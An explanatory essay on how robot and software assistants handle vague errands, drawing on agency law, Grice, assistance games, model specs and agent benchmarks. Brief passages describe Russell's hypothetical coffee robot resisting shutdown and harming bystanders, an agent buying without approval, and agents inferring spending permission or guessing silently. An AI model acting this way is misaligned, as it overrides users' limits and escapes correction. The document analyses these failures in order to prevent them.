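# How robot assistants should handle vague errands that involve money and other people

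## What is an underspecified errand, and can robots run one yet?

An errand is a short trip that one person makes for another, usually to buy, fetch or return something. People rarely spell errands out. They leave much of the detail to whoever goes, and an errand is underspecified when the missing details are ones that the person or machine running it needs in order to do what the sender wants. A general-purpose robot, built to do many jobs instead of one, would meet this problem nearly every time somebody sent it out of the house. Suppose someone gives such a robot this request:

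> Get something nice for dinner, we'll be six, and take the ladder back next door.

The user, who gives the errand, is in meetings until five. The household usually spends $70 to $110 on dinner for guests, and its favourite is the fishmonger's fish pie. An old message mentions a guest's nut allergy. The neighbour is out and the side gate is shut. There are two ladders in the garage.

A friend of the family would probably manage all this without a phone call, and would hardly notice making any decisions. There are a good many of them:

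- whether "something nice" means the whole meal or a treat to go with a meal already planned
- whether to buy a finished dish or ingredients, and in the second case who cooks
- how much to spend
- which shop to go to, and what to buy if the fishmonger has run out of pie
- whether the guest with the allergy is coming tonight, and whether to rule out nuts regardless
- when the food has to be home
- which ladder to take
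- where to leave it with nobody in, and whether opening the gate is all right
- which of these can wait until five o'clock, when the user is free to answer

### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing details

Robotics researchers have used the words for such gaps loosely. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) complain that some papers treat ambiguity and uncertainty as the same thing, while others overlook vagueness or include it in one of the other two. Their definitions are simple enough to adopt.

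An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more readings. For example, "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous when the table holds several apples. "The ladder" is ambiguous in the same way, because the garage holds two. Once the robot finds out which ladder the user meant, the ambiguity is resolved.

A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary. Sun and colleagues give the example "Clean this table thoroughly", and in the dinner errand the vague word is "nice". The fish pie is clearly nice and a bag of frozen chips clearly isn't. A supermarket lasagne falls in between, and even the user couldn't say exactly where the boundary is. Asking the user therefore doesn't remove vagueness the way it removes ambiguity, because the user can decide about the lasagne but the next borderline dish raises the same difficulty.

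Underspecification, which Sun and colleagues do not treat as a separate category, means that the request leaves something out. Here, the request includes nothing about price. If the user had added "don't go mad", the spending limit would be vague rather than missing. The user may have a figure in mind and not have bothered to mention it, or may never have thought about the matter. The second is likely for the question of where to leave the ladder, since people who send something back next door tend to picture the neighbour opening the door.

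Sun and colleagues use "uncertainty" only for incomplete knowledge, as when a robot is told to pick up a toy car from under a table but cannot see the car. The instruction is clear, so the robot should go and look. Whether the side gate is locked or just shut is the same kind of uncertainty. The categories overlap in practice. If the neighbour's name were painted on one of the ladders, the robot could resolve an ambiguous phrase by looking, without asking the user.

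The distinctions matter because a robot should handle each kind of gap differently. It can fill some gaps by looking and others by asking the user, while "nice" mostly calls for judgement. A robot that asked about every gap would ring the user nine or ten times during the meetings. Research on clarification has given these gaps uneven attention. Of three robot systems that Sun and colleagues examine, two deal with ambiguous instructions but do not specifically address vague ones.

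None of these categories covers permission. A robot's authority is what the user has permitted it to do, in words or by implication, and a robot can understand a request perfectly but be wrong about its authority. For example, it could work out correctly that the user would love the large fish pie and a good bottle of wine, yet not have permission to spend $160 on them.

### What changes when the robot leaves the house

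Most of the list above would also arise if the user had typed the dinner request into a shopping app. The ladder would not, and it involves a neighbour who never agreed to take part. The neighbour is a third party, meaning anyone affected by the errand who did not give it. So are the fishmonger, the people in the queue and anyone walking a dog past the gate. An errand robot meets third parties in person, while an online order affects them at a distance, through a warehouse and a delivery driver, using routines that others have already worked out.

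A robot also handles people's belongings. If it is asked to return a neighbour's ladder and takes the wrong one from the garage, it gives away the user's ladder and keeps the neighbour's. A shopping agent that picks the wrong ladder on a website has only added the wrong item to a basket.

The user is also harder to reach. Someone shopping online is often looking at the screen when the agent needs an answer, but this user is in a meeting, and the robot may be at a counter with people waiting behind it. The last pie may sell while the robot waits for an answer, and waiting until five may leave too little time to cook.

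Undoing mistakes is the hardest part. A customer can usually cancel an online order before it ships, but fresh fish is awkward to return, and an apology does not repair a neighbour's flowerbed or restore the privacy someone lost in their back garden. Physical mistakes can also injure people. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, points out in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that humanoid robots are heavier than they look, that they fall, and that they may thrash about and hit someone while getting up. The danger is greater if the robot is carrying a ladder along a pavement.

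### What home robots do in late 2026

No robot on the market appears able to run this errand by itself. The evidence comes mostly from news reports and company statements, which, if anything, probably overstate what robots can do.

The nearest thing to a general household robot for hire is the cleaning service of Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup that began sending humanoids into homes in late July 2026. Remote operators control much of what the robots do, which is called teleoperation. According to CBS News, Tau's technicians wear virtual-reality goggles, see through the robot's cameras and step in when its AI gets stuck. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, said in August that the robot "doesn't know where to vacuum" and that humans mostly direct it. By November the company said the robot could vacuum and mop without human help. But a human pilot still performed the motions for making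 beds and folding laundry, and the robot copied them, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

That report summarises a magazine journalist's two bookings. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by then. Each robot costs $50,000 to make. Customers paid $30 an hour in the summer. By November, they paid $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots or $100 for a single visit.

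PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau's robots don't do jobs involving ladders, outdoor work or cash, and that an adult must stay home for the whole visit. These rules sensibly exclude almost every element of the dinner errand, which involves money, a ladder, a trip outside and an absent user.

Neo, a humanoid robot from the company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, notes that it can carry about 55 pounds, enough for many household ladders, and runs for four hours on a charge. But in a Wall Street Journal reporter's 2025 test, Neo did none of the tasks autonomously, and for harder chores a 1X employee in a headset takes control of its body and cameras. In October 2026, the Russian magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то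 пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, still described a robot that works under an operator in a headset. Tesla's Optimus is further off. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla named durability and AI as obstacles along with the hands.

Robots can do some parts of an errand better than they can do the whole. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a task-by-task review from early 2026, found that navigation had reached commercial use while most handling of objects had not. Wheeled robots were delivering restaurant food for Uber Eats in parts of Japan at about 7 km/h, and four-legged ones were working for Just Eat in Britain. They operated in small zones, and the wheeled ones occasionally got stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. The customer chooses and pays for the meal before the robot sets off, so the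 robot carries the food but doesn't decide what to buy or how much to spend.

The task in Epoch AI's review most like the ladder job is taking out the rubbish, which also means carrying an awkward object to a particular place outdoors. No robot had done it from start to finish. One had carried a bag out of a building by lift, about ten times slower than a person would, but it had only one arm and could not tie the bag. Picking groceries off a shelf is difficult for other reasons. *SHOPPER*, a project on robot grasping in real grocery stores, describes dense shelves holding thousands of differently shaped items and reports that no single way of gripping works for all of them.

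Some robots already work in shops as staff. *Wheeled robot shop assistants now serve customers in China's Hefei* (Xinhua, 2026) describes four stores where robots recognise goods, pick them up and hand them to customers. In early November, six robots from the Chinese maker AGIBOT worked a live-streamed 24 hours in a Shanghai shop and, by the company's count, completed 1,730 tasks, 369 of which were fetching or delivering products. *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (Łysoń, 2026) rightly asks how much of that work the machines did on their own. Even if they did all of it, a shop assistant has fixed stock, fixed prices and an employer on the premises, while the robot buying the dinner would be a customer.

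No one knows how long this will last. Koch expects Tau to phase out its technicians around 2028 or 2029, and Goldberg thinks robots need another decade to do home services such as cleaning effectively. Koch has a product to sell, and sceptical forecasts about AI have recently tended to be wrong, so neither date is reliable enough to plan around.

Teleoperation makes a Tau robot's cleaning record, good or bad, weak evidence about how a robot would use its own judgement. When the robot stops short of a customer's private papers, the technician in the goggles may well have made that decision.

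### The Stanford coffee run

In work presented in 2013, a Stanford University team sent a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, to buy coffee on its own from a campus café (Pratkanis, Leeper and Salisbury, 2014, *Replacing the Office Intern*). The person who wanted the drink put money and a written order into a small plastic bag and handed it to the robot. The robot went through five doors and took a lift to reach the café, waited in line by moving along a fixed series of positions, and gave the bag to the employee at the counter. The employee put the cup and the change in the bag and handed it back. The robot set the cup in a holder on its shoulder and returned by the same route.

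One round trip took about 47 minutes (2,835 seconds), including 19 minutes of driving and 14 of getting through doors. The glass doors were heavy and spring-loaded, and the robot's arm was too weak to pull them open, so it gripped the handle, spun its whole base to drag the door ajar, and then wedged itself into the gap. For safety, it did not share lifts with people and called another if one was occupied. Pratkanis and colleagues report three successful full tests, while IEEE Spectrum's *Why Teaching a Robot to Fetch a Cup of Coffee Matters* (2013) reported five in a row. Nobody helped the robot except the requester and the café staff.

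This was impressive robotics, but the errand left the robot almost nothing to decide. The order was in writing. The robot could not overspend, because it carried only the money the requester had put in the bag, and the procedure never required it to read a price or count the change. The staff were untrained, but they had agreed beforehand to let the robot in, and four of them are thanked by name in the paper for their patience.

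Pratkanis and colleagues required that when something went wrong the robot "keep trying until it accomplishes its goal". That is a good rule when a lift button fails to register, but it would transfer badly to errands that involve other people. People would not want a robot on their street that keeps trying a neighbour's shut gate or keeps asking a shopkeeper who has just said no.

### Borrowing evidence from software

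Few robots run errands, so most of what we know about how machines handle vague requests comes from software agents, which are language models that browse shops, fill baskets and sometimes pay. These agents already make the relevant mistakes with real money, including one that bought eggs without its user's approval. Researchers can also test them on the same purchase thousands of times without consequences for real people.

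Evidence from shopping agents is relevant to robots because the model that interprets a robot's requests may be much the same as the one that runs a shopping agent. Epoch AI expects general language and vision models to take a growing role in robots' planning, and reports that the robot maker Figure has already connected OpenAI's models to its machines. Elon Musk has described Grok, his AI company's model, as the future coordinating layer for Optimus. If robots do come to rely on such models, a model that treats $160 as a reasonable price for dinner when shopping in a browser will probably make the same judgment when a robot buys fish in a shop.

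The inference is limited because a street differs from a website. A web page lists prices and ingredients as text, whereas the robot may have to read a chalkboard or ask whether the pie contains nuts. Software tests often use a language model to play the user, and it answers questions at once, but real users may be busy. A tester can reset a simulated shop after each run, but not a real one. The tests also mostly leave out third parties, so a high score on a shopping test doesn't show how a robot would treat the neighbour's garden. Finally, some robots may not separate planning from movement. Engineers quoted in eNCA's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026) worry about systems that go directly from camera images and instructions to motion, because these systems do not behave the same way twice and their builders cannot fully see why they act as they do.

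For these reasons, failures in software probably carry over to robots better than successes do. An agent that breaks a spending limit stated in its instructions, with every price in plain text, is unlikely to respect an unstated one in a noisy shop. Keeping to a limit on a website is weaker evidence that an agent would do so in a shop, where the task is harder.

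## How does a short request carry limits that nobody stated?

"Get something nice for dinner" includes no spending limit, yet nearly anyone would know that $400 is too much. The user also didn't forbid climbing the neighbour's fence, and probably never thought of it. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and AI researchers have each tried to explain where such limits come from. Most of them had people in mind, and they offer arguments and rules but no measurements of robots. Their accounts also imply different answers for parts of the dinner errand.

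### What the speaker expects the hearer to supply

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how people mean more than they say, in lectures at Harvard in 1967 and then in the paper *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice assumed that people in a conversation are cooperating. They can therefore expect certain things of each other, which Grice set out as maxims under four headings:

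- quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more
- quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for
- relation: be relevant
- manner: be clear, brief and orderly

A hearer who assumes that the speaker is following the maxims can work out what the speaker left unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but mentioning it would be no help if it were shut, so the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks it is open. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. He thought practical help worked the same way. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

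The maxims resolve much of the vagueness in the dinner errand. "We'll be six" is relevant only if the food has to feed six. The user said "something nice" when "something" would have been shorter, so an everyday meal won't do. A user who wanted the robot to spend far more than usual would have needed to say so. This user didn't mention price, so the robot has a reason to stay near the usual $70 to $110. Speakers can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. If the user had added "and hang the expense", the usual range would no longer limit what the robot could spend.

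This reasoning assumes that the user chose the words with the robot's knowledge in mind, so it fails when the user forgot something. The robot can learn something from silence about price, because people generally know when they want to spend more than usual, but not from silence about the nut allergy, which a busy host can easily forget. Similarly, "the ladder" suggests that the user had one particular ladder in mind, but the robot can't use the maxims to work out which.

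### What an agent may reasonably believe

Unlike Grice's account of meaning, the law of agency deals with permission. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The Restatement is an influential summary of American case law. A robot can't legally consent to anything, so the rules don't apply to it directly, and who has to pay for an unauthorised purchase is a separate matter. But courts have spent a long time deciding what people on errands were allowed to do, and their standard is worth borrowing.

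An agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act that way, and if that belief accords with what the principal has communicated. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024), a teaching text, divides this into two tests. The belief must be reasonable, and it must rest on the principal's "manifestations", meaning the principal's words or conduct. An agent can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the fishmonger tells the robot that all the best hosts serve oysters. The robot might have good reason to believe that the user wants oysters, but that belief would rest on the fishmonger's advice rather than on anything the user said or did.

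Section 2.02 of the Restatement extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook illustrates the range with a request to repair a car's brakes. The mechanic doesn't need permission to use a particular socket or turn it in a particular direction, but the request surely doesn't cover opening a research laboratory to invent better brakes. Ordering the necessary parts falls between these examples and is most like a purchase on an errand.

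On the dinner errand, paying for a carrier bag and asking the fishmonger what is in the pie are incidental. Signing the user up for a loyalty card to save $5 probably isn't, because it gives the shop personal details and creates a relationship that outlasts the dinner. The errand doesn't cover the $160 meal either, unless the user has done something to suggest that tonight is special.

The legal standard also requires the agent's belief about what the user wants to be reasonable when the agent acts. If the agent reasonably believed at noon that the user wanted dinner for six, but the user sends a message at three o'clock that two guests have cancelled, the agent is no longer authorised to order for six.

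Actual authority covers what the principal wants, but a principal can't give away somebody else's rights. In the ladder case, the user may well be happy for the robot to open the side gate, even though the gate belongs to the neighbour.

### Gaps that shared norms fill

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contingent contract would state what each party must do in every situation that could arise, but hardly anyone writes one. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), citing work by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, describes such contracts as complex and strange. A complete version of the dinner request would need clauses for a closed fishmonger, a seventh guest and a dog asleep on the neighbour's path.

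*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an incomplete contract with an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training. The designer writes down only part of what matters, and the system pursues that part. Human contracts have gaps too, and perhaps always will, but they mostly work because an outside structure supports them. Courts read in terms that the parties never wrote, and people know roughly what their neighbours and colleagues would think of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers work out how people connect a particular incomplete contract to that structure, and then build AI that can do the same.

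The comparison explains a case that Grice's account handles badly. The user probably never thought about the shut gate, so there is no unspoken intention for the robot to recover. The limit comes instead from norms that both households follow, such as not going into someone's garden uninvited, or not leaving a ladder where it helps a burglar reach a window. A robot that didn't know these local norms would still get this wrong, however well it knew its user.

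Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer a research agenda, but its practical weakness is that it has no method for deciding which norm applies when two conflict. Here, the norm of returning borrowed things promptly conflicts with the norm of staying out of the garden.

### Treating the request as evidence

AI researchers have a mathematical account, the assistance game, which also goes by the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game with two players, a human and a robot, who always receive the same reward:

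> r(s, h, a; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, h is what the human does, a is what the robot does, and θ (theta) is what the human wants. For the dinner errand, θ would include how much the user minds spending money, likes fish and cares about the neighbour's flowerbed. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible value of θ, and the human knows the prior too.

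The robot therefore has to maximise a reward it can't see, and the human's behaviour is its main evidence. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although no one made either a goal in its own right. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes the human as having an incentive to behave informatively. A request is one way to do that. How someone left a room could also be evidence, even though they weren't trying to communicate anything.

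On receiving the request, the robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

> P(θ | request) = P(request | θ) × P(θ) ÷ P(request)

A possible set of wants, θ, becomes more likely if a person with those wants would probably have made this request, and less likely if they would probably have put it differently.

Some invented numbers show how Grice's maxim of quantity works as a calculation. Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities. From past dinners, it estimates a 90% chance that tonight is an ordinary evening with guests, and a 10% chance that the user is celebrating and would gladly spend much more. A user planning an ordinary evening would leave out the price 60% of the time. A celebrating user would usually mention the occasion or raise the budget, and would leave both out only 15% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the ordinary evening and 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 for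 the celebration. After the robot rescales these to add up to one, the chance of a celebration falls from 10% to just under 3%.

Suppose the robot can buy either a $90 fish pie or a $160 dinner of pie and good wine. The wine adds $70 to the price. It is worth $60 to an ordinary user, for a net loss of $10, and $170 to a user who is celebrating, for a net gain of $100. At a probability of just under 3% that the user is celebrating, the expected net value of buying the wine is about minus $7. The robot therefore buys only the pie, having inferred a spending limit that nobody stated. Whether it should ask the user instead is a separate calculation that depends on how much the question would inconvenience them.

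Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped develop the theory, uses a robot sent for coffee to explain the point of hiding the reward. A robot whose entire objective is to fetch the coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. As Russell puts it in *Human Compatible* (2019), it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In a 2017 TED talk, Russell added that such a robot might also taser the other customers in Starbucks in case they got in its way. A robot in an assistance game would treat the same request as evidence that the user would rather have coffee than not, other things being equal. It would learn almost nothing from the request about how the user values the people in the queue, so it would still rely on its prior beliefs about what people want. If the user reached for the off switch, the robot would treat that as evidence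 that it was about to do something the user wouldn't like.

The basic game has only one human, which is a serious gap for errands. θ describes what the user wants, so the neighbour's flowerbed counts only as far as the user cares about it. A robot working for an inconsiderate user would be inconsiderate too. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the theory to a robot that acts for several people who want different things. They warn that those people may then have a reason to mislead the robot about how much they want something. In one version they study, people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then tries to maximise everyone's total payoff. Anyone who wants to mislead the robot has to accept a worse option, which may discourage lying. Talking to the robot requires no such sacrifice, so a shopkeeper can freely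 exaggerate by saying that the shop will close for good unless the robot buys the lobster.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI developers have had to turn ideas like these into instructions. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both documents are meant mainly for software, but a robot running on such a model would start from the behaviour they describe.

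The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) required an assistant doing a long task to act within a "scope of autonomy" that it shared with the user. The scope covered which sub-goals the assistant could pursue, how much time or money it could spend, and when it had to stop and ask. The assistant could not go outside the scope, even for the user's own good, but it could ask for a wider one. Every scope also needed a time after which the assistant would stop acting until someone confirmed a new scope. OpenAI suggested storing the scope as a record with fields such as a maximum cost and a latest time.

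In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London without mentioning a budget. The assistant guesses a limit, replies with a short plan that includes "Total budget authority: $4000", and asks whether to go ahead before spending anything. An errand robot could send a similar plan before leaving the house: dinner for six, up to $110, no nuts, home before five, ladder returned next door if somebody is in. The user could approve that in a few seconds before the first meeting, but if the meeting has already started, the robot has to infer the limits.

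OpenAI also warned that constant confirmations could train people to approve everything without reading it, and it told the assistant to avoid trivial questions by assuming that users want roughly what "an average, reasonable human being" would want. It counted spending money as a side effect, along with deleting files and sending emails. The assistant was told to keep side effects small, to prefer actions it could easily reverse over ones the user would have to undo, and to limit disruption to other people as well.

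OpenAI has updated the Model Spec several times since then, and reorganised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has five core values, and one of them, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. This is close to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's point about where missing terms come from.

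In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from "root" level, where no user can override it, to "user" level, where a user can. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he also reports an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference. Overriding a user-level rule takes an explicit instruction, so a user who says nothing about side effects hasn't waived the rule. A request to "take the ladder back next door" therefore doesn't permit a robot to trample the flowerbed on the way.

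Under the new version, the model also should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. A robot that may not enter the garden shouldn't persuade someone else to carry the ladder in. OpenAI now also addresses overconfident guesses about what people want. The model may consider what a user would decide after some thought, but it should not treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made".

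In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) prefers cultivating judgement to relying on rules, and wants Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. The constitution separates the immediate request from the user's final goals and from background standards that the user might not think to mention even if asked. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out without necessarily fixing them. Similarly, if a robot in the user's garage sees that the neighbour's ladder has a cracked rung, it should mention the crack, and not take the ladder to be repaired at the user's expense.

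The constitution treats third parties as people whose interests count but whose instructions Claude doesn't have to follow. The neighbour's interests therefore count directly, whereas in the two-player assistance game they count only as far as the user cares about them. The constitution also says that being unhelpful is never automatically "safe", so a robot shouldn't simply come home with nothing whenever it is unsure.

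For the dinner errand, OpenAI's 2025 approach is clearer about money, and Anthropic's handles "something nice" more naturally. Neither settles the borderline cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle hard cases. Both companies also admit that their models don't always follow the documents.

### Where inferred limits go wrong

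Norms differ between households, and even more between countries. Neighbours on some streets walk through each other's gates all day, which would be an intrusion elsewhere. Wine is a welcome part of dinner in some homes but would offend the guests in others. A default based on the average, reasonable person therefore depends on which people were included in the average.

The average is only a starting point. An agent's authority depends on what it reasonably understood from this particular principal, so the household's own record of $70 to $110 should count for far more than any national figure. The prior in an assistance game can likewise differ from one home to the next. This works better for money, where the robot has past receipts, than for the neighbour, about whom it may know nothing. For such cases, OpenAI's 2025 text sensibly suggests choosing something acceptable across all the plausible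 scenarios. Keeping the ladder in the garage until the neighbour comes home would be acceptable on either kind of street, though the robot would return it a few hours late.

A robot that is good at inference may also wrongly conclude that it has permission. It might reason that the user wants to impress these guests, that the guests would like wine, that there is none in the house, and that the user would think $70 a fair price for it. If the robot is 90% sure of each step given the ones before, it should be only 66% sure of the conclusion. A robot that finds each step convincing on its own may not notice how much doubt has built up.

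Agency law offers some protection because the robot's belief about what the user wants has to rest on something the user said or did, and a long chain of guesses soon loses that connection. A robot could also tighten limits on slight evidence but loosen them only on strong evidence. An old message about a nut allergy would be enough to rule out nuts, but one past purchase of expensive wine wouldn't be enough to justify buying more. This approach makes sense when an overly tight limit only makes dinner duller, but less sense when caution also has serious drawbacks, for instance if the last pie sells while the robot hesitates over $5.

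The objection specific to assistance games is harder to answer. Uncertainty about what the user wants protects the user only if the robot has a roughly correct idea of how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's new belief depends on both the action it saw and the human's entire policy, meaning what the human would have done in every other case. In the example above, suppose the robot wrongly thinks that celebrating users leave out the price just as often as everyone else. The request then gives it no evidence about whether the user is celebrating, so its estimate of that chance stays at 10%. The expected value of the wine rises from about minus $7 to plus $1. The robot calculates correctly from its wrong assumption and spends $160, even though it estimates a 90% chance that this is too much.

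One answer is that the example ignores how much people care about being asked. If unrequested spending annoys an ordinary user as much as losing even $2 would, the expected value turns negative again. But this also shows that the result is fragile, since a $2 error in the robot's model of its user determines whether it spends $70. Another answer is to have the robot notice when its model is failing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a robot that chooses not to act when it loses confidence in its reading of a human's actions. This helps when people behave in ways the robot doesn't expect, but it wouldn't help with the wine, because a request that leaves out the price looks normal to a robot with the wrong model.

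So some limits should apply whatever the robot infers. Askell and colleagues prefer judgement to rules, but they accept that clear rules make most sense when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. The nut allergy is such a case. The robot can leave nuts out of the whole meal even if it thinks the allergic guest is very unlikely to come, since this rules out only a few dishes.

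## What can the robot infer about the user, and what must the user tell it?

Most of an errand's missing details are either ones the robot can infer from the user's past behaviour or ones the user must supply. For example, the robot can learn about a guest's nut allergy from an old message, but the user has to tell it whether that guest is coming tonight. A robot that confuses the two kinds of detail will ask the user about things it could have looked up and make up things it could not have known. The evidence on how well machines tell them apart comes mostly from software agents and simulated users, with a few studies of real people.

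### Sorting the dinner errand

From the household's receipts, messages and calendar, the robot could probably work out:

- the usual shop and the usual dish
- the usual cost of a dinner for guests
- that one of the family's friends is allergic to nuts
- which ladder belongs next door, if there is a receipt for the other one or a message about the loan

It would need the user for:

- whether tonight is a special occasion
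- which guests are coming
- what time everyone wants to eat
- whether "something nice" means the whole meal, and if so whether anyone wants to cook
- anything that has changed since the user made the request

What the robot can infer depends on what the household writes down. If the calendar had an entry for somebody's fortieth birthday, the user wouldn't have to tell the robot the occasion. Only the neighbour would know where to leave the ladder, so the robot can neither infer this nor learn it from the user. For other missing details, the robot needs to look around. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personal agents, includes tasks in which the agent has to notice that something is missing and then either ask the user or explore its surroundings.

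An entry on the first list is evidence that the item matches the user's tastes, but it isn't permission to buy it.

### A test that separates the two

In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the division between what an agent can infer and what the user must tell it. They filled the 26 apps of a simulated iPhone with data about a fictional person, Jordan Avery, and turned the contents into a diary of 3,051 events, such as restaurant bookings and bank transfers. Each agent received the whole diary and 130 requests that left details out. For example, "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" doesn't include the restaurant's name, the time or the number of people. The agent could find the restaurant in Jordan's past bookings, but it had to ask for the time and the party size. A language model playing Jordan had those details and was instructed to give them only when asked.

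Reviewers checked that each missing detail belonged to exactly one group. Where the diary gave mixed evidence of a habit, they edited the diary to make the habit clear. They also tried to pick answers that differed from the app's defaults, so that an agent would rarely succeed by leaving the defaults unchanged. On average, a request left out about two details that the agent could infer and 0.89 that it had to ask about.

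The scoring separates actions from choices. An agent that books a table at the wrong restaurant has completed the action but got the choice wrong. A task succeeds only if every action and choice is right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven agents, completed 91.6% of the required actions but only 47.7% of the tasks. It was right on 76.3% of the choices it could infer and 51.3% of those that depended on the user's answer.

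Ning and colleagues also measured the questions themselves, using two ratios:

> recall = details the agent obtained by asking ÷ all details it could learn only by asking

> precision = details the agent obtained by asking ÷ all requests for information it made

Suppose the dinner errand contains four details that only the user knows. The robot asks about the occasion, the guests, the time and which fishmonger the family uses, then asks about the time again. It has obtained three of the four details, so its recall is 75%. A robot with low recall has to guess what the user wants. Only three of the five questions obtained a needed detail, so the robot's precision is 60%. Low precision means that it is wasting the user's time.

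Opus 5 had a recall of 44.2% and a precision of 65.8%. The other six agents had lower recall, between 10.6% and 25.7%. When the agents asked something, they nearly always worded it clearly, so their difficulty was recognising that they needed to ask.

Later models also seldom ask for missing details. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate computers for different kinds of people. Users left out the most detail on tasks that involved finding information. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarification question in 23.0% of those cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

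### Silent guesses and silent defaults

Ning and colleagues read every failed attempt by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller Chinese model. They sorted the errors by where the missing detail should have come from and whether the agent had detected that it was missing.

| | The agent never noticed the gap | The agent noticed and filled it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the user knew** | Silent default: it booked a round trip on the dates the app had filled in | Silent guess: it took "with friends" to mean four people at most and ordered a car too small for five |
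| **The diary showed it** | Missed inference: it booked a Japanese restaurant without the bar seating Jordan usually chooses there | Wrong inference: it logged Jordan's "usual morning workout" as a run, though Jordan had switched to cycling |

At least one of these errors appeared in 89% of Sonnet 5's failures and 84% of Qwen's. When Qwen guessed without asking the user, its written reasoning often included the question "should I ask?" before it settled on an answer.

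A fish counter has defaults even without a pre-filled form. The pie on display may be the size for four, or the fishmonger may reach for the bag that this family always gets. A robot that accepts either has made a silent default, which may be harder to catch than one on a phone, where the dates are on the screen. A silent guess would be more like reasoning that guests on a Thursday are probably colleagues, and that colleagues probably eat at seven.

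A robot that guesses has already detected that information is missing, so a stricter rule about when to ask could help. That rule doesn't help when the robot hasn't detected the gap. To catch such gaps, it could go through a fixed list of questions before setting out (how many, what time, any occasion, any allergies) and check where each answer came from.

### More history, or more questions?

A longer record helps mainly with the details a robot can infer. When Qwen saw only the 50 diary events most relevant to a task, its score on those details rose from 35% to 63%, and the other 3,000 or so events added nothing. More history barely changed the score on details that only the user had, and Qwen's recall of them fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as it saw more of the diary. A long record nearly always contains something that looks like an answer. After a dozen ordinary dinners, a robot has good reason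 to think that tonight's is ordinary too, so it wouldn't ask about the birthday.

Real people are also harder to predict than Jordan Avery, whose habits the reviewers had tidied up. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 28 to 44 days of daily logs from 42 people, added synthetic events to fill the gaps, and had 54 models predict each person's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday preferences. With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. With the full log, they averaged 47.2%, and the best model reached 55.0%. Even with a personal profile and a condensed summary of the person's survey answers, the best model got only 73.2%. The survey covered preferences people seldom state, which are harder to infer than a favourite shop, but a robot with a month of receipts still should not be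 very confident about what its user would find "nice".

The other approach is to have the agent ask before it starts. Ning and colleagues added a questioning phase in which the agent read the request and the diary, listed what it couldn't settle, and put those questions to the user. The effect on Claude Sonnet 5 was large:

| Claude Sonnet 5 | Asking only during the task | With a questioning phase first |
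|---|---|---|
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% |
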